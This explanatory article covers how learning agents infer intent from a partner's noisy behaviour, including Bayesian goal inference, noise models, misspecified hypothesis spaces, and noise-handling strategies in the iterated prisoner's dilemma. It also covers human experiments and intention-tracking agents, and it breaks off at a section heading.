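# How learning agents read intent into a partner's noisy behaviour

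## How a random action comes to look deliberate

Opponent modelling is a technique in artificial intelligence in which one agent builds a model of how another agent chooses its actions. An agent here is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, such as a robot, a poker program or a language model playing a game. The name comes from early work on chess and other competitive games, as Albrecht and Stone explain in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), but many researchers still use it when the two agents are on the same side.

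Some opponent models do not represent the goals of an agent's partner (the other agent in the interaction, friend or rival). Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, predicts the partner's next move from the frequencies of its past ones. Other models explain the moves by what the partner wants, believes and intends. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. It lets an agent predict its partner in situations where there are no past moves to count, but the agent may also see a purpose in an action that was a slip, an experiment or the output of a random number generator.

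Over-attribution of intent means giving purposeful explanations of a partner's behaviour more probability than the evidence, correctly modelled, supports. Whether an observer has made this error depends on the evidence, not on what the partner actually intended. If the evidence warrants a 32% chance of hostile intent, an observer who estimates 84% has made the error even if the partner was hostile, while one who estimates 32% has not, even if the act was an accident.

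The definition works in a laboratory even if there is no fact of the matter about intentions, because the experimenter wrote the partner's program and knows how probable each of its moves was. An observer that expects "right" four times in five from a partner that flips a fair coin is wrong about the probability. One reason to doubt that there are facts about intentions comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described an "intentional stance" in which an observer treats an object as a rational agent in order to predict it. He allowed that people may take this stance towards anything whose behaviour it predicts well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and casts doubt on whether behaviour alone can separate agents from non-agents, even in principle.

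### From actions back to goals

The standard mathematical account treats goal inference as planning in reverse. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, set out an early version, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the idea against human judgement. The starting point is a forward model: given a goal and a setting, how probable is each action from an agent that plans more or less rationally? Bayes' rule then turns the model round:

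P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a goal explains what the partner did. The second, the prior, is the probability of that goal before the partner acts. The prior also determines the hypothesis space, the set of explanations the observer can consider. A goal outside that set has a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the partner does.

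In the first experiment of 2009, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals and rated at several points which one it was heading for. Some mazes had a solid wall in the way, and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, people rated the goal it could have reached by going straight through as less likely, in effect comparing the dot's path with the one it would have taken to that goal.

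The method extends from goals to beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people a student who walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and comes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he had wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck was parked out of sight. The researchers' model produced the same inference. Across 73 such scenarios, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements of desire and 0.78 with their judgements of belief. The researchers had excluded five of the original 78 scenarios because the behaviour in them did not fit a rational agent, so the correlations do not show how people interpret such behaviour.

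Researchers on artificial agents use the same calculation under other names. Albrecht and Stone call it type-based reasoning. The agent holds a list of known types of partner and updates the probability of each type after every move. If the list includes the partner's true type or a similar one, the agent can often identify it after a few observations. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) gives language models a verbal version of the task, in which they judge whether a set of premises entails a hypothesis about somebody's hidden intention.

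### Four sources of randomness

Baker and colleagues begin their 2009 article with a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. Their three models explain her turn differently. Only the model with a single fixed goal attributes it to chance, as noise in how she pursues that goal. A model in which goals can change infers that she changed her mind, and a model with subgoals infers an errand, perhaps a letter she had to post first.

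Execution noise arises after the choice, when the partner intends one action and another takes effect. It is common in golf. A player cannot be certain where a difficult shot will end up, so a ball in a bunker is weak evidence of where the player was aiming. Baker and colleagues mention golf as a game their framework could handle, but in their mazes they assumed that every action produced the intended movement.

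Decision noise is randomness in the choice itself. Researchers usually model it with the softmax, which makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × value), where β is the inverse of a "temperature". If one of two actions is worth one unit more than the other, an agent with β = 2 takes the better one 88% of the time, and an agent with β = 0.5 takes it 62% of the time. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to take either. Observers have to assume a value of β. In the maze studies, the value that best matched people's judgements varied with the stimuli, from 2 in the first experiment to 5 in the third, where the paths were less noisy.

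Exploration noise comes from the random actions that a learning agent occasionally takes on purpose, because it cannot learn the value of actions it never tries. Its partner sees only the action, so it may mistake an experiment for a signal or a threat. Albrecht and Stone warn more generally that exploratory actions may influence the other agent in unintended ways.

In *Re-imaging the intentional stance* (Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues, 2020), 24 students played rock-paper-scissors in a brain scanner against four supposed opponents: a professional player, a person following a script, an intelligent program and a program following a script. In reality, a computer picked every move at random. When the students believed that the opponent was actively trying to win, brain regions associated with reasoning about other minds became more active, and in interviews afterwards nobody expressed doubt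 about who the opponents were. The students got their belief from the instructions and not from the moves, so the study does not clearly show that people read intent into random play. It does suggest that random play did little to dislodge the belief. The choice of game may have helped, since a professional might also play at random, because nobody can exploit a player who picks rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

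Whether a mistake looks deliberate depends on the kind of noise an observer assumes. Under decision noise, large mistakes are much rarer than small ones. Suppose a partner takes an action worth five units less than the alternative. An observer who assumes a softmax with β = 2 gives that mistake a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and will prefer almost any hidden goal that explains the action. But if the partner's actions actually misfire one time in ten, whatever the stakes, the mistake had a probability of 1 in 10 and no hidden goal is needed to explain it.

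### A noise rate set too low

Take the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Defecting pays the individual better whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both defect. Suppose that the partner intends to cooperate with probability 0.95 and that execution noise flips 10% of all actions, in either direction. The agent observes a defection, which can come about in two ways:

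- The partner meant to cooperate and the action flipped: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095.
- The partner meant to defect and the action went through: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045.

The probability of an accident is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%. An agent that knows the true rates should consider an accident roughly twice as likely as a hostile choice.

If the agent instead assumes that only 1% of actions flip, the two products become 0.0095 and 0.0495, and the probability of an accident drops to about 16%. The probability it assigns to intent rises from 32% to 84%, even though it saw the same defection and started with the same good opinion of its partner.

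Accident and intent are equally probable when the assumed noise rate equals the prior probability of an intended defection, which is 5% in this example. If the agent assumes a lower rate, intent becomes the better guess. An agent can therefore reach the wrong verdict without being far wrong about the noise, since assuming 4% is enough. An agent that assumes 30% noise makes the opposite error. It puts the chance of an accident at 89% and will excuse a good deal of real hostility.

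If intentions persist from one round to the next, repetition makes the discrepancy worse. Suppose the partner is either a steady cooperator, with prior probability 0.95, or a steady defector, and it defects twice in a row. At the true noise rate, there is still a 19% chance that the partner is a cooperator who slipped twice. The agent that assumes 1% noise puts that chance at about 0.2%. Both agents should now suspect a defector, and the one that assumes 1% noise is almost certain of it. The correctly informed agent still has a roughly one-in-five chance of being wrong, which is reason enough to try cooperating again, as the forgiving strategies for the noisy game do.

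In the extreme case, the agent assumes that its partner's behaviour contains no noise, so it must attribute every deviation to a reason. Albrecht and Stone note that many methods assume deterministic choices because this makes models easier to learn and plans easier to compute. They add that such methods cannot represent a partner that randomises deliberately or makes mistakes.

### A hypothesis space without a random partner

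Correct noise rates don't help an agent whose list of explanations leaves out the true one. Suppose an agent considers two goals. A partner with goal A moves right 80% of the time and a partner with goal B 20% of the time, so both behave somewhat noisily. The agent sees ten moves to the right and six to the left.

Each move to the right multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each move to the left divides them by 4. The six moves to the left cancel six of the moves to the right. The remaining four bring the odds to 4⁴, or 256 to 1, so the agent is almost certain that its partner is pursuing A.

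Now suppose the agent also considers a third hypothesis, that the partner flips a fair coin, and gives all three the same prior. The observed sequence has a probability of 0.5¹⁶, about 15 in a million, under the coin hypothesis and 0.8¹⁰ × 0.2⁶, about 7 in a million, under goal A. The probability of A therefore falls to about 31%, while the coin gets about 69% and B gets the tiny remainder. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as ten to six in about 45% of 16-move runs, so the agent didn't need a goal to explain what it saw.

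When the list contains only A and B, the longer the agent watches a random partner, the surer it tends to become of one goal or the other. Suppose the coin-flipping partner makes 100 moves, 55 to the right and 45 to the left. A fair coin produces a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time, yet the surplus of ten rights gives odds of 4¹⁰ for A over B, more than a million to one. If the coin had been on the list, the same moves would have favoured it over A by nearly five million to one. The agent's confidence tends to grow because the typical surplus increases with the square root of the number of moves, and the odds increase exponentially with the surplus. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, found the same behaviour in evolutionary biology, where researchers compare possible family trees of species. When the candidates are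 about equally wrong, Bayesian selection still tends to favour one of them with high confidence.

Bayes' rule can be applied correctly and still favour a wrong hypothesis, because it only ranks the hypotheses it is given. Albrecht and Stone note that an agent model may receive all the probability and still be almost arbitrarily incorrect, since it only had to give the observations some probability above zero. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives an example in which one hypothesis fixes the success rate of a process at a given value, and its rival holds that the rate is lower, with every lower value equally likely. If the data are n successes in a row, the evidence favours the fixed value by n + 1 to 1, however small that value is. After 16 straight successes, a hypothesised success rate of 1% is therefore favoured by 17 to 1 over its rival, even though such a run is extremely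 improbable at that rate.

A formal condition from game theory rules such cases out. Albrecht and Stone recount that Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update by Bayes' rule come to predict each other's play correctly, provided that their beliefs give positive probability to every event that actually has positive probability. The beliefs of the agent with two goals don't meet this condition, because a fair coin is certain to send half of all moves to the right in the long run, and that has probability zero under either A or B.

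Including a random partner among the candidates barely weakens the inference when the partner does have a goal. A partner pursuing A will typically make about 13 of 16 moves to the right, and A then keeps about 97% of the probability even with the random partner on the list. Another remedy is to test each model on its own instead of against rivals, and to drop it when the observations are too improbable under it. This can take many moves. If A were true, ten or fewer rights in 16 moves would occur about 8% of the time, which is too often to reject A by the usual 5% standard. Over 100 moves, A predicts 80 rights, so a count of 55 would be more than six standard deviations too low and A could clearly be rejected.

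Adding more goals to the list does not help, and may do harm. An observer could explain a small detour on someone's way home as a stop at the market or the post office, and could fit any path perfectly by assuming enough stops. Baker and colleagues recognised this danger in their own subgoal model, writing that "any random deviation could in principle be explained this way." Bayesian inference limits the problem only if complicated goals start with a lower prior. The 23 people in the team's third experiment seem to have been similarly reluctant to infer complicated goals. They inferred a stop when large detours repeatedly passed through the same spot, but not when an obstacle explained the detour or when the deviations had no point in common. The subgoal model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with their judgements.

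However, the instructions had told these people that they were watching intelligent aliens, so they were never given the option of judging a dot to be purposeless. Baker and colleagues proposed adding a layer of inference to decide whether a moving thing is an intentional agent at all, but left this to later work. *Agents and Devices* (2018) took up the question for artificial observers. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises its method as computing the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" or as a "device".

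### Guarding against an intention that is probably absent

An agent may retaliate even when it correctly judges that a defection was probably an accident. The earlier defection had a 32% chance of being intentional. If the agent loses three units by missing a real intention and one unit by a false alarm, its expected loss is 0.32 × 3 = 0.96 units if it lets the defection pass and 0.68 × 1 = 0.68 units if it guards against it. The agent therefore does better to guard. With these losses, guarding is better whenever the probability of intent exceeds 25%.

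This agent guards, just like the one that assumed 1% noise and arrived at 84%, but the two respond differently when the costs change. If the two errors cost the same, the accurate agent lets the defection pass, and it starts to guard only when a missed intention costs a little over twice as much as a false alarm. The mistaken agent guards even at equal costs, and stops only when a false alarm costs more than five times as much as a miss. An experimenter can therefore tell a wrong belief from a reasonable precaution by varying the payoffs, but not by observing retaliation at a single set of payoffs.

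Some agents take precautions that don't depend on any belief about the partner. The classical minimax method for games such as chess plans against the worst that an opponent could do. Albrecht and Stone mention it as a fallback for an agent that keeps rejecting its own models, and they note the need for safety because a strategy tuned closely to an inaccurate model leaves the agent open to exploitation. A minimax player treats every opponent as a perfect enemy without assigning any probability to the opponent being hostile, so its caution is a policy rather than an over-attribution of intent. Direct evidence of over-attribution requires an experiment in which the partner's true randomness is known and the agent's own probabilities, or predictions that depend on them, can be inspected.

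Mistaking a random action for a deliberate one can cause three kinds of harm. It can spoil coordination, as when an agent punishes a slip and its partner, reading the punishment as hostile, retaliates. It may also weaken self-tracking, which is the agent's ability to tell which role, state and past actions are its own, and goal retention, which is its continued pursuit of an assigned goal. Few steps separate the misreading from the damage to coordination, and an experimenter can often trace them move by move. Failures of self-tracking or goal retention are at most indirect evidence of the misreading, because an agent can lose track of its role or drop its goal without misreading anyone.

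## Telling accidents from intentions in the noisy prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, an accidental defection looks the same as a deliberate one. In the version that many computer tournaments use, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. They play many rounds without knowing which will be the last, so each can respond to the other's earlier moves. Steady cooperation is the best they can do together, since taking turns exploiting each other averages only 2.5 points each per round.

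Tit-for-Tat is the best-known strategy for the repeated game. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous one. Two Tit-for-Tat players cooperate for ever if nothing goes wrong. Suppose, however, that execution noise turns player A's third move into a defection:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | C | C | D (accident) | C | D | C |
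| Player B | C | C | C | D | C | D |

The players now take turns punishing each other, and only another accident can stop them. In each round, one player is due to defect and the other to cooperate, and noise is equally likely to flip either move. If it flips the defection, both players return to cooperating, but if it flips the cooperation, both start to defect and earn 1 point a round until the next accident.

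Like the minimax player, Tit-for-Tat holds no beliefs about intentions. But it retaliates as if every defection were deliberate, so its losses show how much an agent can lose by reading intent into accidents.

### Why the average falls to 2.25

Let noise flip each move with probability ε, independently of the other moves. Mutual cooperation can then follow any of the four possible outcomes of the previous round:

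- After mutual cooperation, no move must flip: probability (1 − ε)².
- After either of the two outcomes with a single defector, exactly one particular move must flip: probability ε(1 − ε) each.
- After mutual defection, both moves must flip: probability ε².

These four probabilities add up to (1 − ε + ε)² = 1, and the same is true for each of the other three outcomes. So if all four outcomes have probability 1/4 in one round, they also have probability 1/4 in the next. Because any outcome can follow any other, the game approaches this distribution from every starting point. The long-run average payoff falls from 3 without noise to (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, which is what two players would earn by tossing coins.

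Noise eventually reduces cooperation between two Tit-for-Tat players to about 50%, and a lower noise rate only delays the decline. If each move flips with probability ε, the probability that a player cooperates in round t is (1 + (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. This falls to 55% by round 10 when 10% of moves flip, but only to 75% by round 34 when 1% do. Over 200 rounds, the players average about 2.27 points per round at 10% noise and 2.46 at 1%. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily low noise drastically worsens Tit-for-Tat's performance.

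Tournaments only partly support this, because their games are finite and their players varied. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, recount that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive a move, and Tit-for-Tat was still the best strategy. In a rerun of his second tournament with a 10% chance of misperception, Tit-for-Tat finished sixth out of 21.

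### Forgiving without diagnosing

The simplest remedies forgive some defections, whatever their cause. Generous Tit-for-Tat, which goes back to Molander, cooperates after a small fraction of defections. If two such players each forgive one defection in ten, their long-run average payoff rises from 2.25 to about 2.91 at 1% noise and to about 2.52 at 10% noise.

More forgiveness would raise these averages further, but a selfish partner could take advantage of it. A partner that defects once gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it then cooperates while the generous player punishes it, it loses 3 points in the next round. If the generous player forgives with probability g, the expected loss is 3(1 − g), which exceeds the gain as long as g is below one third. With these payoffs, a player can therefore be quite generous without making deliberate defection worthwhile, at least when noise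 is rare. Molander likewise concluded that some unconditional generosity need not expose a player to exploitation.

Tit-for-Two-Tats follows a fixed rule of retaliating only after two defections in a row. It therefore does not retaliate against isolated accidents, but a partner can exploit it by defecting every other round, as a program called TESTER did in Axelrod's second tournament.

Contrite Tit-for-Tat corrects for a player's own accidents. If it defects by mistake, it accepts the partner's retaliation and keeps cooperating, so the partner retaliates only once. This requires knowing that the defection was a mistake. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. They found that contrition was even better at restoring cooperation among players that had adapted.

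People react to noise much as the theory predicts. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that accidents reduced people's cooperation when their partner followed strict Tit-for-Tat, and they too recommend generosity. But generosity treats accidents and deliberate defections alike. A player that could tell them apart could forgive accidents and still punish deliberate defections.

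### The Derived Belief Strategy

Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, proposed telling accidents from intentions by comparing each move with the partner's past behaviour. They took the idea from a British officer's story of the First World War. After a salvo landed near the British trench, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the apology was convincing because it fitted the German infantry's past behaviour.

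Their program, the Derived Belief Strategy, works in four steps:

1. It learns rules. The program groups the partner's moves by the outcome of the round before, which gives four situations. If the partner has responded in the same way the last three times a situation arose, the program adopts a rule such as "after mutual cooperation, it cooperates". Before it has learned any rules, it assumes that the partner plays Tit-for-Tat.
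2. It treats a deviation as provisional noise. When the partner breaks a learned rule, the program keeps the rule and counts one violation. If the partner obeys the rule the next time the situation arises, the count goes back to zero.
3. It keeps or drops the rule. If the count passes a threshold, which was 4 in the best version, the program concludes that the partner's behaviour has really changed. It then moves all its learned rules into a set of default rules. It goes on planning with these but no longer uses them to detect noise, and it discards them once new observations contradict them.
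4. It plans ahead. The program searches for the moves that will earn most over the next 60 rounds, on the assumption that the partner's rules stay fixed.

The search in the last step needs to work out only four values for each future round, because each predicted response depends only on the previous outcome. Otherwise, the program would have to search a tree of possible futures with over a billion nodes by the fifteenth round. When the program has no rule for a situation, it estimates how often the partner cooperates, giving more weight to recent rounds.

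Au and Nau decided against using such averages throughout because accidents can cluster. At 10% noise, a game of 200 rounds has an 84% chance of two accidents in a row and a 16% chance of three. A cluster can shift a recent average enough to make the program end a good relationship. In the same tournament, they entered a strategy of this kind that had a separate forgiveness rule but no noise detection. It placed around 30th in three runs and around 70th in the other two.

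### One accident and one change of strategy

Suppose the program has cooperated with a Tit-for-Tat partner for nine rounds and has learned that the partner cooperates after mutual cooperation. In round 10, noise turns the partner's move into a defection. The program gets 0 points instead of 3 and counts one violation of the rule. It still predicts that the partner will cooperate next, and its search finds that it should cooperate too, because defecting would earn 5 points and then 0 when the partner retaliates, while cooperating would earn 3 in each round. Both cooperate in round 11. In round 12, the partner cooperates again, as the rule predicts, and the violation count returns to zero. The program has lost 3 points to the accident, but no series of retaliatory defections has followed.

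Now suppose that the defection in round 10 was intended and that the partner defects from then on. The program observes the same move and responds in the same way, by cooperating in round 11. The partner defects in rounds 11, 12 and 13. The program has now recorded three defections in a row, each following a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. It adopts the rule that the partner defects in this situation, discards the Tit-for-Tat assumption that this rule contradicts, and defects from round 14. A Tit-for-Tat player would have defected from round 11, scoring 1 point instead of 0 in each of those three rounds, so the program ends up 3 points behind.

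In this example the violation count never exceeds one, because mutual cooperation does not occur again and so the partner cannot break that rule again. The threshold matters when a situation recurs. If earlier accidents had already taught the program that its partner cooperates after a lone defection, the partner would have to break this second rule repeatedly, and the program would tolerate six or seven defections instead of four. The exact number depends on whether the program drops a rule when the count exceeds 4, as Au and Nau write, or at the fourth violation, as implemented in Axelrod, an open-source library of strategies for the game.

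The program classifies a deviation by whether it persists, without estimating the probability that a particular move was deliberate. It therefore treats a single deliberate defection as an accident and would mistake an improbable run of accidents for a change of strategy. Au and Nau acknowledge that a "hypocrite" could exploit this by playing Tit-for-Tat most of the time and occasionally defecting. With each such defection, the hypocrite would score 2 points more and the program 3 points fewer.

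### Tournament results

The strategy's main test was the noisy category of the 2005 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma competition, in which 165 programs played games of 200 rounds with 10% noise. The programs could not detect when noise had changed their own moves, so they could not use contrition in its usual form. Au and Nau entered nine versions of their strategy. All nine finished in the top 25 and seven in the top ten. The best came third, with an average of 408.0 points a game, while Tit-for-Two-Tats came 30th with 388.4 and Tit-for-Tat 33rd with 388.2.

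The two programs that beat Au and Nau's were "masters" supported by "slave" programs. The rules allowed each participant to submit 20 programs, and some entered one master and 19 slaves. The slaves recognised their master by a prearranged series of opening moves, then cooperated while it defected against them. They defected against everyone else. The winning master averaged 433.8 points and the runner-up 414.1, but their whole teams averaged only 379.9 and 351.7. According to Au and Nau's own analysis, their program would have won if the rules had limited such teams to ten programs.

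Against the 105 programs that did not belong to such teams, the best version reached mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for Tit-for-Tat and 55% for Tit-for-Two-Tats. It cooperated with a defecting partner in 15% of rounds, compared with 20% for each of the other two. It was about as good as Tit-for-Two-Tats at sustaining cooperation and harder to exploit, as one would expect of a player that distinguishes accidents from deliberate moves reasonably well.

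*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a later independent study, ran 50,000 tournaments in which 5% of moves flipped. The Derived Belief Strategy had the highest median score, at 2.573 points a round. The next two strategies, which the researchers had trained with noise, scored 2.534 and 2.515. The Derived Belief Strategy took six times as long to run as one of these two.

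### Partners without clear rules

The method works only if the partner behaves regularly enough for a deviation to stand out. Au and Nau think such partners are common in this game because, as Robert Axelrod argued, players whose behaviour is clear find it easier to sustain cooperation. In a contest like rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, players try to hide any pattern.

Au, Kraus and Nau (2007), in *Symbolic Noise Detection in the Noisy Iterated Chicken Game*, tested how well the idea works in two other games. In Chicken, two players compete for a prize and both get nothing if neither gives way. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. They asked 37 students to write programs for each game, then put a filter around each program to correct apparent accidents in the partner's moves. The filter was simpler than the original method because it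 immediately treated every deviation from a rule as noise, instead of waiting to see whether the deviation persisted.

In 300-round games with 10% noise, the filter made about 25 corrections per game in Chicken, of which 71% were right, and about 27 in the Battle of the Sexes, of which 59% were right. Random corrections would have been right 10% of the time. The filter wrongly classified deliberate moves as accidents about seven times per game in Chicken and eleven times in the Battle of the Sexes.

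Scores rose by less than 1% on average in both games, and around half of the programs in the Battle of the Sexes did not gain at all. The researchers attribute the difference in accuracy to how often the pair of choices stayed the same from one round to the next, which without the filter was 82% of the time in Chicken and 72% in the Battle of the Sexes. Accuracy also made little difference to the strongest programs, which mostly defected whatever their partner did and so had little use for a corrected history.

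A partner that flips a fair coin is the extreme case. In any given situation, the coin takes seven tries on average to produce three identical responses in a row, at which point the Derived Belief Strategy adopts a rule. About half of the partner's later moves in that situation will break the rule, but the program treats them as provisional noise and resets its count of violations whenever a move fits the rule. The program drops the rule only after five violations in a row, which take a fair coin 62 tries on average. If the situation comes up every other round, the program will keep a false rule for about 124 rounds, more than half of a 200-round game.

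The program can model a partner that cooperates with some probability between 0 and 1, but it uses such estimates only for situations in which it has found no rule. If a random partner happens to respond the same way three times in a situation, the program wrongly infers a rule. Requiring more responses would make this error rarer, but it would also slow the learning of real rules, which the program needs to detect noise.

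### When players can see intentions

One way to measure the harm done by uncertainty about intentions is to remove the uncertainty but keep the accidents. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013) did this with people in *It's the thought that counts*. Participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas on computers. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. In two conditions, noise flipped each move with probability 1/8. Players in the first saw both the move their partner had chosen and the move that was carried out, while players in the second saw only the move that was carried out. A third condition had no noise. The data for the second condition and part of the third came from an earlier experiment by the same team. Each of the 338 participants took part in only one condition.

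The researchers also varied how much cooperating helped the partner. A player who cooperated always lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3 points in the low-benefit game and 8 in the high-benefit game. The percentages below show how often players chose to cooperate in the last four games of a session, after they had time to learn.

| | Noise, intentions visible | No noise | Noise, intentions hidden |
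|---|---|---|---|
| Low benefit | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| High benefit | 75% | 78% | 59% |

When the agents could see each other's intentions, they could recognise accidents, and cooperation returned to roughly the level without noise even though just as many moves misfired.

The experiment measures the value of knowing intentions, and over-attribution may account for only part of it. Rand and colleagues did not ask players what they believed about their partners, so the results do not show that players misread accidents whenever intentions were hidden. In the low-benefit game with hidden intentions, the only equilibrium is for both players always to defect, so a player could have had good reason to give up on cooperation without misjudging anyone.

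The researchers estimated which mix of 17 strategies best explained players' choices. Strategies that ignored the actual outcomes accounted for 77% of players in the low-benefit game and 69% in the high-benefit game. These figures include people who always cooperated or always defected, and so ignored intentions too. Without them, about 55% and 52% of players responded to intentions alone. When a partner's intended and actual moves had differed in the previous round, the player's next choice matched the intended one 82% of the time.

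Some players punished defections that they knew were accidental. In the low-benefit game, about 15% followed a strategy that counted a round against the partner if the partner's intended or actual move was a defection, and retaliated after two such rounds in a row. These players could see when the partner had meant to cooperate, so they cannot have punished accidental defections because they mistook them for intended ones. The researchers suggest that they may have disliked earning less than their partner, or worried that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first. In the high-benefit game, about 19% made the opposite error and forgave an intended defection if it had accidentally turned into cooperation.

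People also looked further back when intentions were hidden. Among the cooperative strategies, 74% in the low-benefit game and 81% in the high-benefit game looked back at most one round when intentions were visible. When intentions were hidden, this fell to 43% in both games. The researchers take this as a sign that players were using longer histories to work out what their partner had meant, much as the Derived Belief Strategy does.

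Many players also treated a partner's first defection as a possible accident. When a partner defected for the first time after unbroken cooperation, players kept cooperating 66% of the time in the high-benefit game with hidden intentions, but only 29% of the time in the low-benefit game, although accidents were just as common. Players in the low-benefit game had less to gain from continued cooperation and met more partners who defected on purpose, so they may have retaliated sooner either because of the stakes or because they had good reason to be suspicious.

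## Two players who each infer the other's intentions

A player using the Derived Belief Strategy waits to see whether a defection is repeated. A player could instead estimate, after every defection, how likely it is that the partner meant it, and forgive the defection if it was more likely an accident. Good estimates should help against a partner with a fixed strategy. The outcome is less obvious when the partner also estimates intent, because each player then uses the other's response to a suspected defection as evidence.

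A preprint from August 2026 describes simulations of this situation. The players played a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which noise flipped each intended move with probability ε. The researchers built two kinds of player, which learn and plan the same way but differ in what they treat as a move.

### Moves as facts and moves as evidence

A move-tracking player treats the executed moves as the state of the game. If its partner tries to cooperate but defects by accident, the state is "I cooperated, my partner defected". The player can learn how often defection follows cooperation, but it counts accidental and deliberate defections together. Its model is a Markov decision process. Demekas, Heins and Klein (2023) built earlier players of this type in *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

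An intention-tracking player treats the two players' intentions as a hidden state and the executed moves as noisy evidence about it, which makes its model a partially observable Markov decision process. It relies on two tables of probabilities:

- The observation model gives the probability of each move for each intention. An intention to cooperate produces cooperation with probability 1 − ε and defection with probability ε, and the reverse holds for an intention to defect. The researchers put the true noise rate into this table, so the player cannot go wrong by assuming too little noise.
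- The model of the partner gives the probability that intentions will change from one round to the next. The player learns this table by keeping a tally of the changes it infers, and updates the probabilities at regular intervals.

The most important entry in the second table is the cooperative prior, p, which is the probability that the partner will intend to cooperate after a round in which both players intended to.

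Both kinds of player choose their moves by active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent values actions for what they achieve and what they reveal. The player gives each plan a score called expected free energy, which is lower, and therefore better, if the plan should lead to high payoffs, clarify what the partner currently intends, or show how the partner's intentions respond to events. A player may therefore cooperate after a quarrel partly to find out whether its partner will return to cooperation.

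### When one defection passes as an accident

When an intention-tracking player sees a defection, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the partner meant to cooperate:

P(accident | defection) = εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p))

As before, accident and intent are equally probable when the noise rate equals the prior probability of an intended defection, which here is 1 − p. An accident is therefore the better explanation if

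p > 1 − ε

At 10% noise, the player forgives a defection as an accident only if it had expected cooperation with a probability above 90%. This threshold rises as noise falls, because accidents become rarer.

Because the player learns the cooperative prior p during the same noisy game, noise affects both p and the threshold it must exceed. After 500 rounds of self-play, in which the intention-tracking player plays against a copy of itself, p was 0.954 at 5% noise, 0.907 at 10% and 0.761 at 15%. The corresponding thresholds are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, so the player just passes the first two and clearly fails the third. The probability of an accident is about 52% at the two lower noise rates and 36% at 15%. More noise lowers the threshold, but between 10% and 15% p falls about three times as far.

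The player reads a partner's defection as an accident only after mutual cooperation. At 10% noise, this requires the learned probability that the partner will cooperate to be above 0.90. That probability is 0.81 after both have intended to defect, and 0.62 after only the player has. Once either has intended to defect, the player therefore takes the partner's next defection as deliberate, even if it is an accident.

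### Judging five rounds together

The players plan several rounds ahead, so the researchers extended the condition to a window of h rounds. They compared two hypotheses. Under the first, the partner intends to cooperate in all h rounds, which has prior probability p^h. Under the second, it intends to defect in all of them, and this hypothesis receives the whole of the remaining probability, 1 − p^h. If the window contains k defections, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by a factor of ((1 − ε)/ε)^(h − 2k). The first hypothesis therefore remains more probable as long as

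k < ½ × [h + ln(p^h / (1 − p^h)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)]

At 10% noise and with a window of five rounds, the calculation runs as follows:

- The prior probability of five cooperative intentions is 0.907⁵, or about 0.614.
- The logarithm of the prior odds is ln(0.614/0.386) = 0.464.
- The logarithm of the noise ratio is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197.
- The limit is ½ × (5 + 0.464/2.197), or about 2.6, so the player can forgive two defections in five rounds.

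A partner that always means to cooperate stays within this limit 99.1% of the time, while one that always means to defect does so 0.9% of the time. The table also covers the other two noise rates and the cooperation the researchers observed in self-play.

| Noise | p | p⁵ | Defections forgiven in five | Steady cooperator within limit | Steady defector within limit | Observed cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
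| 5% | 0.954 | 0.79 | 2 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 80% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.61 | 2 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 60% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.26 | 2 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 25% |

The researchers conclude that cooperation collapses because p⁵, the probability that cooperative intentions survive for five rounds, falls. Once it is below one half, hostility is the more probable hypothesis before the players see any evidence. The players can still tell noise from hostility, since the limit stays at two defections and separates the two hypotheses almost perfectly at every noise rate.

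### Success against Tit-for-Tat, collapse in self-play

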